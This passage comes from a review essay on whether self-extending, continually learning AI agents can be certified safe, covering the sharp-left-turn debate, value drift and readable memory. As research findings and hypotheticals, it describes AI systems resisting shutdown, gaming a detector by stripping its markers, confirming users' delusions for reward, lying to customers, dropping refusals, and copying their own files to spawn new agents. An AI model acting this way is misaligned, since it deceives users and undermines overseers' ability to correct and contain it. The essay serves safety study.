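$$R_t(X_T) = \mathbb{E}[h(X_T) \mid M_t].$$

A product is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if there are times $t < t' < t^*$ for which

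$$R_t(X_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(X_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

A corresponding condition for alignment uses a measure of misalignment in place of risk. The argument is that novelty guarantees that later products will be harder to predict, so the products that pass a check today may not represent the risks of later ones.

But harm can be predictable even when a system's products are not. A sandboxed program could simulate a coin with an unknown bias, recording one flip, then two, then three, and so on. Each record is longer than the last, so it is harder to predict in full. The observer also learns something about the bias from each record, which helps predict all later records. The program therefore meets both conditions for open-endedness, and with unlimited storage it would meet them forever. Yet nothing ever acts on the records, so the observer can be sure the next one will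 be harmless without knowing what it will contain.

This program is safe because of its surroundings. If the sandbox also contained software that executed whatever text it received, some sequence of flips might happen to be a destructive command. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a related result about lists of approved tools. If one approved tool is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), an agent can pass it a dangerous program as data while using only approved tools.

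The argument of Sheth and colleagues also contains a mathematical slip. They infer that a product with a higher expected loss has a lower expected probability. With the usual logarithmic loss, a single product to which the observer gave probability $p$ has a loss of $-\ln p$, so a higher loss means a lower probability, but this isn't true of averages. Suppose the observer always gives the earlier product a probability of 0.4, but gives the later one 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The later product then has a higher average loss (about 2.36, compared with 0.92) and also a higher average probability (0.455, compared with 0.4).

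| | Expected loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier product | 0.92 | 0.400 |
| Later product | 2.36 | 0.455 |

The later product is higher on both because the logarithm heavily penalizes very low probabilities. This error is easy to fix by using expected loss throughout the argument and leaving out probability.

The condition for failed certification has a more serious problem. It uses $R_t$, the observer's estimate at time $t$, for both products. An observer who meets the condition therefore already expects the later product to be too dangerous, and has good reason to refuse the certificate. The more worrying case is a danger that the observer doesn't foresee, which in the same notation would be

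$$R_t(X_{t^*}) \le \epsilon < R_{t^*}(X_{t^*}).$$

Here the later product looks acceptable when judged at time $t$, but not after the observer has seen it. Novelty and learnability don't imply that this will ever happen, as the coin program shows. Even when it happens, the original estimate may have been sound, because unlikely outcomes sometimes occur. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their alignment condition doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their risk condition doesn't follow from those two properties alone either.

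### What remains of the argument

A more modest claim still holds, which is that a check on today's products is not evidence about later ones without a further assumption that connects them. In a strict example from Gumbau Mezquita, testers add one test a day, and each day's version of the system answers all the tests so far correctly and everything else incorrectly. Every version has a perfect record but would fail the next day's test. From the results alone, nobody could distinguish this system from one that is right about everything. Such a system is unlikely to arise by accident, but the example shows that even an endless series of perfect results proves nothing about untested cases.

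Reading the code does not solve the problem in general. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to self-modification. If an update rule can turn some safe programs into unsafe ones, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will change whether it is safe.

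A lasting certificate is possible for some systems whose behavior never stops changing, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes otherwise. In one counterexample, a program is safe if it always gives an answer, and the update rule swaps 0 and 1 in a program's answers and makes it hang whenever it would have answered anything else. This rule can break a safe program, since one that always answers 5 becomes one that never answers, and it also meets the theorem's other conditions. But a program that always answers 0 becomes one that always answers 1, then one that always answers 0 again, and so on forever, and it is easy to prove that every version gives an answer.

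Real systems have limited memory and running time. Franco and Gershenson show that the safety of such systems is decidable in principle, provided a program can recognize the dangerous actions, but the check can take too long to be practical. A tester who can only observe the agent's choices may have to try every state its context could be in. If the context holds 10 entries with 100 possible values each, there are $10^{20}$ states. Testing a billion states per second would still take more than 3,000 years.

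These are worst-case results. Franco and Gershenson rule out a method that approves every safe agent and no dangerous ones, but they say explicitly that they are not arguing that safe agents are impossible to build. A method that rejects some safe agents can still approve only safe ones, and that is often sufficient for a developer who can choose a design that is easy to check.

A growing library becomes harder to check because its methods can be combined. Forty methods can form about a trillion subsets, even ignoring the order of use. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this exponential growth as a fundamental limit on checks before deployment. Franco and Gershenson prove that two programs can be dangerous together even though neither counts as dangerous alone. In their proof, however, the second program already contains the dangerous behavior and just needs its input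 in a disguised form. The proof is therefore weak evidence about methods that are harmless in the ordinary sense.

### Assumptions that would carry a check forward

One candidate is that every new product consists of parts already proved safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from a finite set of operations proven to be aligned, and requiring that the systems always halt. This works only if combining aligned operations always produces an aligned system. Two programs that always halt will also halt when one runs after the other, but safety may not carry over in the same way. Reading a private file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other can leak the file.

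A safety check made in advance may still work if the system's access stays fixed however much it learns. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states the rule that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". An agent could write a tool for making payments, for example, but the tool would not give it access to a bank account. The safety check would then cover what the system can access, which changes less often than what it can do. Liu and colleagues relied on this approach for the Mendel Gödel Machine, which ran in containers with no network access. They did no dedicated safety audit of the agents it produced, and they call for a fresh review before anyone uses such agents outside the sandbox. Fixed access protects people only if the system cannot get out of the sandbox and nobody takes anything harmful it produces outside.

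A check can also remain valid for later versions of a system if it covered every choice those versions are allowed to make. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that analyze data. If a system may follow only a fixed set of paths, and researchers have validated a rule that covers any choice among them, developers can replace the model or edit its prompt without new evidence. The guarantee limits one kind of statistical error and doesn't cover other harms.

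Some assumptions concern the world outside the system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) shows that a system's internal record can't fully certify that the system has kept to its intended goal if the same record could occur with or without drift. Outside labels, well-designed samples and assumptions about the kind of drift can still support statistical guarantees. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises a similar issue about Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to verify systems against a safety specification and a model of the world. Those guarantees depend on the specification and on the model's accuracy, which is hard to ensure in a changing environment.

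Developers who can't defend any of these assumptions have to keep repeating the checks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends recording which version of each component a check covered, and marking the check as stale when that component changes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) state the conditions under which it stops being valid and the events that require a new assessment.

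Repeated checking takes time, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that keeps running after a change has no valid check until the new one is complete. Pausing the system avoids this, but users then have to wait after every change.

### Replies to three opposing views

Some researchers think that groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves, but a group could also coordinate on something harmful. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in controlled settings is not evidence of safety over long periods, and that agents can also make each other's failures worse. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that closed groups of self-evolving agents tend to lose their safety rules, and describes cases in which agents that first refused dangerous instructions gradually stopped refusing. It explains this partly by an analogy with entropy, which is less convincing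 than the cases.

Another view is that open-ended search mainly benefits safety, because it finds weaknesses that developers can then fix, as Rainbow Teaming does for language models. Sheth and colleagues call this an important positive case, but reply that the same ability to adapt and discover can produce failures that are harder to predict once a system moves beyond the conditions people have tested. This seems right, and the two positions are compatible, since a developer can use open-ended search as a testing tool without releasing an open-ended agent.

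The most skeptical view is that nobody can enforce safety on such systems, and that trying to may only slow down valuable work. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that studying the risks early could prevent both harmful failures and excessive regulation later. In their introduction, they are stricter and say that researchers must address the risks before further development. The milder answer addresses the complaint about excessive caution, but it leaves open what developers should do if the constraints fail. In that case, studying the risks would not make deployment safe, and the paper's main claim would imply that developers should not deploy these systems.

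## The case that abilities will outgrow alignment

Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance whether a growing system will stay safe. Some researchers predict more specifically that the system's abilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment (the match between its goals and the ones its developers intended) will not. If they are right, the system could keep passing checks until it reaches a situation where it can do serious harm.

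### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of this argument is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses that some team's AI will eventually start to perform well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its alignment to prove shallow at the same moment, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

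His main analogy is the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want, a gap Ecoffet and colleagues also describe. People became able to reason about reproduction but didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. The same brains got people to the moon, although evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering.

Soares thinks this happens because many different training tasks reward the same skills of forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. Training therefore pushes very different systems toward those skills, but nothing pushes their goals toward the intended ones as strongly. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that matches the intended one in every training example and differs elsewhere, because that goal causes no errors during training.

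Soares also thinks that growing ability would damage a system's existing alignment. He imagines a company whose AI pursues objectives described in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the training that discouraged wishful thinking still works, but the training to accept shutdown fails, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running.

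The prediction is hard to test. Soares says in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and he concedes that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He also describes his essay as more a summary of his position than an argument for it.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

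Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, supplies more of the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He starts with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, though nobody gave them new data. Byrnes says this kind of progress needs three ingredients:

- **Generation:** something produces new ideas or variants.
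- **Selection:** something keeps the better ones.
- **Open-ended accumulation:** new ideas build on the ones that survived, without a fixed end point.

Biological evolution has all three, and so does science. Byrnes points out that people have roughly the same brains as 100,000 years ago, when they were making stone tools. They have since invented mathematics, industry and nuclear weapons without anyone outside humanity giving them larger brains or better training data. Language models, by contrast, had improved because people kept supplying more data, larger networks and better training methods.

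Byrnes sees the sharp left turn as the point when AI systems begin open-ended learning on their own. It needn't involve larger models or AI systems that do AI research. In early 2025 he judged that no publicly available model had the three ingredients to any significant degree. People can permanently drop a belief they find to be mistaken, and scientists correct their textbooks, but a model could accumulate knowledge only within a conversation or when its developers trained it.

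Self-extending systems are attempts to build this loop, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has a version of each of its three parts. But the loop has so far run only on narrow tasks, and growth in *Hyperagents* leveled off.

### Judging by experiment and by discernment

Byrnes divides selection into two kinds. One uses new evidence from outside, such as results from an experiment or a market. The other uses what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Evolution uses only outside evidence, mathematicians who worked before computers could check proofs used only discernment, and most human inquiry uses both.

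Computers can judge results perfectly only in some fields. A chess program can detect checkmate, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof. When Byrnes wrote, AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself, and he warned that this might soon change. AI systems have since proved several. His account would predict success in mathematics first, because a program can check a proof but cannot check a business strategy or a theory of ethics in the same way.

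Byrnes imagines a cynic replying that fields without outside evidence hardly make progress. He sees some truth in this but thinks it goes too far. Researchers need discernment to choose experiments and interpret the results, and some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement.

The gates in current self-extending systems use both kinds of selection. Some run a program against tests, which is a small experiment. Others, like OMNI's, ask a language model which ideas are interesting. This relies on the model's judgment, and its mistakes can build up if no outside evidence corrects them.

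### Why motives might not keep up

Byrnes thinks biological evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons, so he uses a story instead. A designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She can't put that goal into their minds directly, so she gives them drives that lead to it, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sweet food. She tests her humans in Africa, where the design works, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

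When she returns, the drives are still there, but people respond to them in ways she never tested. They drink Coca-Cola, explore video game landscapes, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. People created these options themselves. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the system's own inventions put it in situations unlike those its designer tested.

Abilities survive such a shift, he argues, because experiments and consistency checks work in any orderly world. The method that worked for physicists in the 17th century also works for biotechnologists now. A system has no comparable way to test whether a new option is good in the sense its designer meant. A self-extending system that invents a new way to raise money will find out whether the method works, but not necessarily whether its developers would have approved.

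Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, two other writers on AI risk, think Ev should be fairly satisfied, since people still have children and have not gone extinct. Byrnes replies that the story doesn't show whether she should be, because many different aims could have led her to the same design. He relies only on her being surprised, which is a weaker conclusion than Soares's because a surprise can be harmless. One reader of the essay noted that people still avoid injury in a world full of cars, and expected AI training to give similar priority to a rule against killing people.

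### Fast growth and lagging motives

The name "sharp left turn" combines a claim about speed with a claim about motives. Without the speed, the argument has four steps:

1. A future system runs the whole loop of generation, selection and accumulation with little human help.
2. The loop takes the system far beyond the situations its developers tested.
3. The loop corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct departures from the intended goals.
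4. Developers can neither give the system goals that hold up anyway nor correct the goals as they change.

A system's motives could change or stay the same whether its abilities grow quickly or slowly. Speed mainly affects whether people have time to notice and correct a change. Byrnes expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run. He thinks it might take a couple of years, and that developers will waste that time.

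### Pope on what evolution threw away

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, disputes the evidence for a sudden jump. In most species, an animal passes on its genes but almost nothing it has learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If culture passes on one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge grows about 100,000 times as fast as it could through evolution. Even if culture passes on only one millionth, the factor is more than 1,000.

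On this account, human abilities jumped because culture removed a bottleneck, without any sudden improvement in brains. AI training has no bottleneck of that size. Developers put most of their computing into one large run instead of millions of tiny ones whose results they delete. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing that work would add little.

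This is a strong objection to using human history as evidence of speed. Byrnes answers that Pope explains how people transmit ideas but leaves out how they select and build on them. That seems only half fair, because although Pope says little about selection, his account of culture is about accumulation. Byrnes also denies that the human case was a single jump from no science to some science. He thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years.

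Pope's reasoning implies that growth in self-extending systems should speed up when agents start to keep what they learn, although his essay doesn't discuss this. A library saves some of what an agent would otherwise lose at the end of a task, much as culture saves some of what would die with a person. The size of the speedup should depend on how much useful learning agents used to lose. One conversation teaches an agent far less than its training did, so there is no reason to expect a speedup anywhere near the human one. But agents work in very large numbers. According to *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* (2026), they collectively gain research experience much faster than any individual person, yet no method of updating them has made them as good at whole research projects as people become after years of practice.

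Pope also objects to the evidence about motives. Modern people are new brains that learned in different surroundings, not ancient people moved to a new environment, so the invention of condoms doesn't show how a trained system behaves when its situation changes. This objection weakens Soares's analogy for a model whose training has ended. It weakens the analogy less for a self-extending system, which keeps learning after release in surroundings its developers did not choose.

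He thinks abilities could still grow fast in two other ways: AI systems could do AI research, or they could seek out data that makes them more capable. He expects AI systems to stay aligned in the first case. As evidence, he pairs each of eight alignment techniques with each of eleven recent advances in building and training models, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. He also urges researchers to measure this. Most of those advances are efficiency gains or modest design changes, so they are weak evidence about a system that begins to learn by itself.

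Pope considers the data route riskier because models get their values mainly from data, and repeated training on their own output could move them away from human values. He calls the risk manageable, partly because he expects progress in a new field to need new data from that field. Byrnes strongly disagrees with treating data as the limit. He argues that a system with good discernment could learn a lot from published papers that people have analyzed poorly.

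### Millidge on judging and doing

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, turns Soares's claim around in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so a system's grasp of what people value should extend further than its power to act. He gives five reasons:

- Developers often build a reward model, the part that scores behavior during training, by adding a small component to a large language model. It works well without much effort.
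- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such simple remedy.
- In mathematics and computing, checking a solution is often easier than finding one.
- People are much better at criticizing outcomes than at producing them.
- Young children know what they want long before they can get it.

Byrnes accepts part of this. He opposes making a super-plague, for example, even though he doesn't know how to make one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

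A small reward component can work well because the large model it is built on already represents the relevant facts, but the component may still judge unfamiliar cases badly. Some work is also harder to judge than to do. For example, writing a program is usually easier than establishing that nobody can break into it. Millidge intends the rule of assuming the worst about anything unfamiliar to apply to values, where it is sensible. But a system that keeps inventing will keep producing outcomes that nobody has judged, so the rule would block much of what it invents.

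The larger problem is that Millidge mostly defends a claim Soares doesn't deny, that AI systems will understand human values. A system can know what people want without having that as its goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the same distinction, arguing that a system's confusion about what its supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in the kind of system he expects. His argument therefore counts against the fear that AI will misunderstand people, but only partly against the claim that its motives will fall behind its abilities.

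A model's understanding would count for more if developers added a new method to the library only when the model judged its likely results acceptable. Millidge warns that even then, a system optimizing directly against a reward model could find that model's weak points, especially if the system is more powerful than the model. Agent 114 similarly exploited a weakness in a much simpler judge, its detector, by removing the markers the detector relied on.

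### Whether people could correct the motives

Byrnes considers several ways developers might do better than Ev. They could stay involved at every step and update their instructions as the system discovers new options. He likes how people use language models this way today, but doubts it will last, since an AI that ran a company would have to keep working out new things without waiting for approval. He also thinks some plans for automated safety research are circular. In his view, an AI that made researchers ten times as productive would already be running the loop by itself, so researchers would have to solve the problem before they could safely use it.

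A second hope is that the system's good motives will persist. It might apply all its inventiveness to an assigned problem, such as designing a protein, and none to finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes considers this an open question and says the answer depends on details of the algorithm.

Developers also have tools that Ev lacked. They can inspect a network's internal workings, test it in a sandbox, and perhaps set an explicit goal where Ev could set only drives. Byrnes supports inspection and sandbox testing but doesn't expect them to give high confidence, just as knowing people well today doesn't tell him what humanity will be like in the distant future. He leans pessimistic about explicit goals because they would have to survive an unlimited series of new ideas, which has no precedent.

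Finally, people could give AI systems humanlike social instincts and accept whatever those systems come to want, as each generation does with its children. Byrnes calls this a cop-out, though he thinks it is possible. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly suggest that it might be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

The claim that developers cannot keep the agents' motives aligned is therefore the least certain of the four steps. Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years, but a company could check on its agents every day. The analogy is most worrying for a system that people cannot supervise closely or whose changes they cannot reverse.

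### What they have written since

Soares and Byrnes have both kept their positions. Soares and his co-authors still consider it very likely that an AI far more capable than people would pursue the wrong goals (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). On December 4, 2026, Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* that the main threat he works on was the same as in 2019, an AI that learns as the brain does, which he believes would be more powerful than language models.

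In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Byrnes offers an explanation for the difference in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He says that language models get most of their ability by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless, whereas a system that goes far beyond human knowledge would have to choose actions by their results. Without new safety techniques, he argues, such a system would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

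Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. To make progress comparable to humanity's, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would compound. Byrnes concludes that the models would have to select ideas based on goals about results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. One commenter objected that people in the same box would also pursue goals, but their social instincts would restrain them, and a model might acquire something similar through imitation. Byrnes replied that models can imitate what a person knows at a given time but not the process of learning something wholly new. His reply addresses whether models can make such progress, but not whether a model that did learn this way would lose its humanlike restraint.

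Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that agents that store methods in files aren't doing what he calls "real" continual learning, because notes, databases and longer conversations add information without giving the model new concepts. He proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject without changing its weights. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not develop the subject further.

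Byrnes's reason is that a model passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader first has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication. Byrnes thinks a model with unchanged weights would have to work through the whole chain again for every word, and that it has too few layers to do so. A commenter replied that the model can write down what its later layers worked out for its early layers to read, and that further training could teach it to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that such notes are only a longer textbook. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning of this depth, because the field already has many useful concepts that no one has applied yet.

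*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* defines continual learning more broadly than Byrnes does, counting any agent that undergoes lasting updates while in use. Hermes and OpenClaw meet this definition but not his. An agent that corrects a faulty step in a saved skill resembles a scientist correcting a textbook, which was one of Byrnes's examples of accumulation in 2025. On his stricter account, though, the agent can only recombine concepts its backbone model already has.

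If Byrnes is right about this, today's file-based libraries don't meet the first condition of his argument, because they can't support the full loop. He would worry most about agents that also update their weights from experience, since those changes are the hardest to read and undo. File-based agents could still become less safe, because an agent can save a harmful shortcut and reuse it without forming a new concept.

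## The case for growth that people can read and undo

An agent that keeps learning after release might still be safe enough to use if people can read what it has learned and undo it. On this view, most of the danger depends on how the agent stores its lessons. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) describe several ways an agent could go wrong by learning on the job, and they consider all of these much more severe when its updates are "unbounded and inscrutable".

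### Bounded and legible updates

An update here is any lasting change to an agent while it is in use. Updates are unbounded if they can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested before release. They are inscrutable if people can't read what the agent has learned. Notes in a text file are legible, but changes to the weights usually aren't, although researchers may be able to interpret some. Subramani and colleagues treat unboundedness and inscrutability as matters of degree.

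A developer could limit how far an agent's weights move from the tested version, but the updates would still be hard to read. People can read a folder of text files, but a folder with no size limit can change the agent's behavior a great deal. Even a size limit only weakly limits that change, because a single line such as "approve refunds without checking the order" can do a lot of damage.

Developers can also remove text memories to return to the model they tested. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), from the same series, calls for legibility and for people to be able to edit any memory and roll back any update. But deleting a memory file doesn't recall the emails an agent sent while following it, or remove copies that other agents have made.

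### One lesson stored in two ways

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) show how much storage can matter. In their experiment, simulated users brought false or speculative ideas to a chatbot, such as a suspicion that their tiles were tracking them. Notes from past conversations showed whether each user checked advice or accepted it without question. The researchers deliberately rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with the trusting users.

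The chatbot learned from this reward in two ways. In one version, reinforcement learning changed the model's weights. In the other, the weights stayed fixed while a program called GEPA rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. GEPA runs the model on many examples, gives the answers and their scores to a second model to try to write a better prompt, and keeps the prompts that score best.

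The resulting prompt contained the whole scheme in plain English. The chatbot was to look through the notes, sort the user into skeptic or believer, and then debunk the idea for a skeptic or confirm it for a believer. The model with changed weights seldom explained in its written reasoning why it corrected some users and not others. A reviewer could do quite different things with the two versions:

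| Task | Lesson in the prompt | Lesson in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find it | Read the prompt before any user meets the chatbot | Compare answers to many users, or hope the model's reasoning mentions it |
| Remove it | Delete the passage about believers | Restore the old weights or train again |
| Keep what is useful | Leave in the advice to cite psychology and suggest therapy | No direct way to separate it from the rest |

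When the researchers removed the harmful instructions from the prompt, the chatbot stopped exploiting the reward. Such edits generally lowered the flawed score and improved performance on what the researchers wanted.

Comparing a model's answers can miss something it learned that is stored in its weights. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* examines a technique that adds a special instruction during training on harmful examples, to keep the model from becoming harmful in general. The trained model seemed well behaved, but restoring the instruction brought the bad behavior back. Researchers found this by looking inside the model, so weights can be at least partly inspected.

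Text also lets a reviewer test one lesson at a time. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) froze an agent's memory after 30 of 40 tasks in one series, then compared runs on the last ten tasks with the full memory and with a single entry removed.

However, if a model already exploits a flaw before GEPA starts, the new prompt may not mention it, even though the prompt is readable. Similarly, a text library shows what an agent has added since release but not the habits it already had.

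### How an agent's values could change

Before release, a company can choose what its model learns from, dropping training tasks that teach bad habits and adding examples of good conduct. But an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever work people give it. Subramani and colleagues compare this to another phase of training whose only objective is to do the job well. They point out that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and that salespeople often get better at manipulation.

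Suppose a sales agent notices that customers buy sooner when it tells them only two items are left, so it saves this as a method. Nobody at the company chose that method, but if it is stored in a text library, somebody could find and delete it. If the agent learned it through changes to its weights instead, the dishonesty might also spread to other tasks, since training on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make a model behave worse more broadly. Subramani and colleagues suggest giving agents that update their weights a small amount of character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, every day before they return to work.

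An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent starts to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. People do this when they start from common-sense morality and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximizing welfare. The result can be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or atrocious, such as a plan to end all suffering by killing everyone.

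Several things could prompt an agent to reflect in this way. An agent that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it might rank one above the others. Developers may also ask an agent to reflect, as Anthropic does in the constitution it wrote for Claude. New beliefs about the world could also make an agent rethink its values. For example, an agent that cares about conscious beings might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist, and then have to work out what it cares about.

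An agent with a lasting memory can save such conclusions and act on them for months. If it has to reason and keep its notes in ordinary language, another model could watch for a note that ranks helpfulness above honesty, and alert someone before the agent acts on it.

It is less clear whether reflection would change an agent's values much. An agent might question only its strategies, or it might start with values good enough that it would keep them after questioning them. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey from the same series, eight of nine safety researchers expected agents of this kind to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant drift in the first such agents able to do most of the world's paid work.

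Values could also spread from one agent to another. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post prompts that call up the same persona elsewhere. Agents with a shared memory wouldn't need people to do this. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, worries most about agents that want long-term influence, because they have a reason to pass that aim on to later copies. An agent could pick up a bad habit during a task, reason its way to a broader goal, and record that goal in a memory that thousands of other agents read.

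A more hopeful view in the Alignment Forum discussion of Mallen's argument is that selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, so if training didn't make a model seek power, its memories probably won't either. This is less reassuring if developers worked hard to suppress scheming during training but did nothing about it afterward.

### When safety training no longer comes last

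Companies have usually made safety changes last, just before they test a model and release it with fixed weights. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage. Companies lose this advantage when an agent learns after release, because its experience at work is then the last thing to shape its behavior.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By month six, nobody is using the model that the testers approved. The paper distinguishes this from looking up a saved file, which does not change the weights. But a growing library of files also makes earlier tests out of date.

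Automated tools can put a model through thousands of test scenarios before release. To test an agent as people will use it, developers would also need to give it months of memories. They could write an artificial memory of the right length, but Mallen thinks they would struggle to imitate the chains of events in a real one, where a lesson leads to an action and the result leads to another lesson.

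Another option is to keep testing agents while people use them. Suppose a company runs 5,000 test scenarios on a model before release. If 1,000 customers each have an agent with its own memory, repeating those scenarios on every agent once a month would take 5 million test runs a month. The company could instead test the model without memories and hope that the results carry over. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that this will be enough for agents whose updates are text-based and sufficiently bounded.

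*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests a less demanding kind of repeated test, in which researchers check an ability before the agent learns something, right afterward, and again after a controlled update. The paper is about measuring what agents learn and retain, but testers could repeat a safety question in the same way. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* also discusses a proposal to run agents through long series of sessions in a sandbox and train a second model to forecast how they will change. Such forecasts will fail if tiny differences in experience grow exponentially. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed measuring this kind of divergence.

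Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's original training text, but an agent may learn it later. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces that each look harmless. If the agent's stored knowledge is readable, a filter can check everything the agent has kept, including pieces that arrived weeks apart.

### Separate services and shared research

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed another way to keep growth manageable. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One of these services develops new services. A translation system therefore never has to extend its own abilities, because a separate development system can build a better translator.

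This separates learning from use. In the earlier website example, the OpenClaw agent wrote its own skill. Under Drexler's model, a development service could instead study records of many deployments and build a separate tool that could access only the staging server. People could test the tool before anyone used it, so safety checks would again come last. The user would have to wait for the tool, and the agent couldn't fix a wrong step immediately.

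Drexler doesn't think human oversight has to slow progress much. People could monitor basic research from outside its fastest loop, then guide the work more closely when developers turn the results into products. He also suggests having some AI services criticize what others propose.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a worry that incentives favor general AI systems, because the more work people hand to a system, the more they gain by making it general. It adds that a collection of narrow tools might behave like an agent even if none of its parts does. Drexler accepts that danger and says AI services could also help people build dangerous agents.

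Language models have also weakened Drexler's case. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that his report neglected foundation models, which learn general abilities before developers adapt them to particular tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler replies that a general model can still fill a narrow role, but he concedes that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought and that developers will probably build them. If the same model runs both a translation service and a payment service, both draw on the same knowledge, so the boundary between them has to come from what each can access.

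In a more recent paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of Meta argue that developers should build AI to do research with people instead of replacing them. People and AI would choose problems, design tests, run experiments and analyze failures together. Weston and Foerster want benchmarks for these collaboration skills, like those developers already have for coding. People who take part in each step have more chances to notice a bad direction and change it.

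They also expect this approach to be faster than full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They offer no experiment to support that claim, and they predict that AI will surpass people in more and more areas, so the speed advantage may well disappear. The safety argument could still hold, but only if developers accept slower progress to keep people involved. People may end up approving work they can't judge if AI produces changes faster than they can understand them.

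### Objections to relying on readable files

Text files are easier to copy than a model's weights. Subramani and colleagues cite a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and uses them to start new agents. It doesn't have to steal the weights, because another copy of a model can read the same files. Subramani and colleagues admit that text may be more dangerous here, but they worry more about values spreading through shared memories that people can't read. Investigators can at least search for copied text, though an agent could reword it.

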